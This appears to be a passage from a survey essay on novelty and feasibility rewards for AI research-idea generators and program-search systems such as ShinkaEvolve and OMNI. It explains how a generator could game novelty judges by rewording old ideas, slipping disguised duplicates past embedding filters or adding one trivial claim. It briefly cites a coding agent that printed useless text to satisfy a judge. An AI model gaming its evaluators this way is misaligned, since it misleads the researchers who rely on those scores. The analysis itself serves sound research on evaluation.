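A few projects train idea generators with a novelty reward. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward ideas whose embeddings are far from those of retrieved papers. A model could increase that distance by renaming the parts of an old method or by proposing something impractical. Even without such training, novelty and feasibility can diverge widely. On the paper's benchmark, the best of 24 models scored 76 out of 100 for novelty, but none scored above 23 for feasibility.

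Another system has separate controllers for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, each trained with its own reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that raising the novelty controller's weight from 1 to 4 increased the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 and reduced the feasibility score from 6.1 to 4.9. This is a trade-off between the two scores, but it doesn't establish whether the ideas were actually more novel.

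*TIGER* (2026) tries to avoid rewarding ideas for their wording. It trains a model to match a particular researcher's taste, and a second model rewrites each idea in neutral language before it is scored for taste, so persuasive writing shouldn't raise the score. A separate judge penalises ideas that repackage existing work. But that judge appears to read the original wording, so new terminology might still fool it. It also compares each idea with a fixed literature review, so it may miss a copy if the review omits the source.

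These reward models are new and little tested. *IdeaReward* (2026) trains one on 19,670 pairs of better and worse ideas and describes the subject as largely unexplored.

Running the proposed experiment and rewarding the result gives an agent no extra reward for rewording an idea, because the reworded idea produces the same result as the original. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model this way. The average result improved over training, but the best result in each round did not, which is a serious limitation for a search system because it needs only one very good idea.

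### ShinkaEvolve's two-step test

Program search already works with measured results. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe a system that keeps an archive of programs and repeatedly asks language models to improve them. It runs each new program and scores the output. Runs can be expensive, so the system first tests whether a program is new:

1. It computes an embedding of the part of the program that the model may change and finds the highest cosine similarity to programs in the same group.
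2. If that similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. Otherwise the program runs without being judged.

Lange and colleagues tested the filter on a geometry problem in which a program must fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. Rejecting every program with an embedding similarity above 0.95 led to much better solutions than running every program. Adding the judge improved the results only slightly, and they conclude that embedding similarity is already an effective proxy for novelty.

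The ablation shows only that removing obvious duplicates saves runs on this problem. It doesn't test whether a judge could find disguised duplicates, because the judge receives only programs that the embedding has already flagged. The judge can keep a program with a small but important edit, such as one changed constant, but it can't reject an old program with new variable names and a similarity of 0.94, which the embedding doesn't flag.

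A disguised duplicate gains little anyway, because it gets the same score as the original when it runs, but it may later be chosen for improvement more often. When ShinkaEvolve chooses a program to improve, it can multiply a performance factor by 1/(1 + number of offspring), which favours programs it has seldom used. If a program has nine offspring, an equally good copy with none is ten times as likely to be chosen. The filter also keeps copies from resetting this count.

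### A language model's sense of what is interesting

Some researchers want agents that keep learning new skills indefinitely. Program search has a clear goal, but these systems must also choose their goals. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that formulas for novelty keep failing at this task because an agent can produce endless variations that differ only superficially. Rewarding learning progress helps an agent avoid impossible tasks, but the agent could still keep learning slightly different ways to arrange silverware forever.

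OMNI uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. This assumes that the model has learned such judgements from human writing. The system gives each task a probability based on the agent's recent progress, then multiplies it by 0.001 if the language model labels the task boring.

The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones (such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three) and 1,023 impossible ones. Agents that practised tasks at random typically learned three of the interesting tasks, those guided by learning progress learned nine, and OMNI's learned 14. OMNI also did better when the boring tasks were rewordings of other tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", which an exact-match check would count as new.

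The researchers had written the boring tasks themselves, and no model was trying to make them sound interesting. The agent was rewarded for completing tasks, not for scoring well with the judge. Zhang and colleagues warn that the judge might stop being a good guide if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever it rated as interesting. They propose continually updating the judge with human feedback. The coding agent described in the previous section, which printed useless text to satisfy a judge, suggests that their worry is realistic.

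A later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code. The archive of past tasks is too long for the model to read at once, so the judge compares each new task only with the most similar ones. If the system fails to retrieve the original, a disguised repeat could pass, as happened with the research proposals.

### When repetition does little harm

Human researchers also repeat earlier work. Reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues noted that the human ideas often combined existing techniques or applied them to new problems. Liu and colleagues collected 160 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, for which a reviewer had said that earlier work established one of the contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them. Some of the objections may have been mistaken, since annotators judged only 59 of 100 such disputes genuine, but a paper can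 evidently be worth publishing even when part of it isn't new.

A strict novelty check would reject a new idea that includes a known contribution. Liu and colleagues inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov accepted 91 of the results, and CoI-Agent accepted 76. A model trained against a lenient check might learn to exploit it by attaching one trivial new claim to an old idea.

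A search can also succeed despite many near-duplicates, because only the best result matters. Discarding 95% of 4,000 short ideas wastes little besides some generated text. ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 program runs to beat the circle-packing result of AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind. On ten programming contests, ShinkaEvolve started from another AI system's solutions and improved the scores by 2.3% on average. The improvement on one contest would have moved the entry from fifth place to second. Most of the changes stayed close to the original algorithms.

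Anyone can check a circle packing by confirming that the circles fit and adding up their radii, so a near-duplicate program wastes at most one run. But someone may carry out an entire proposed research project before discovering that it has already been done, and the people who did it first may never get credit.
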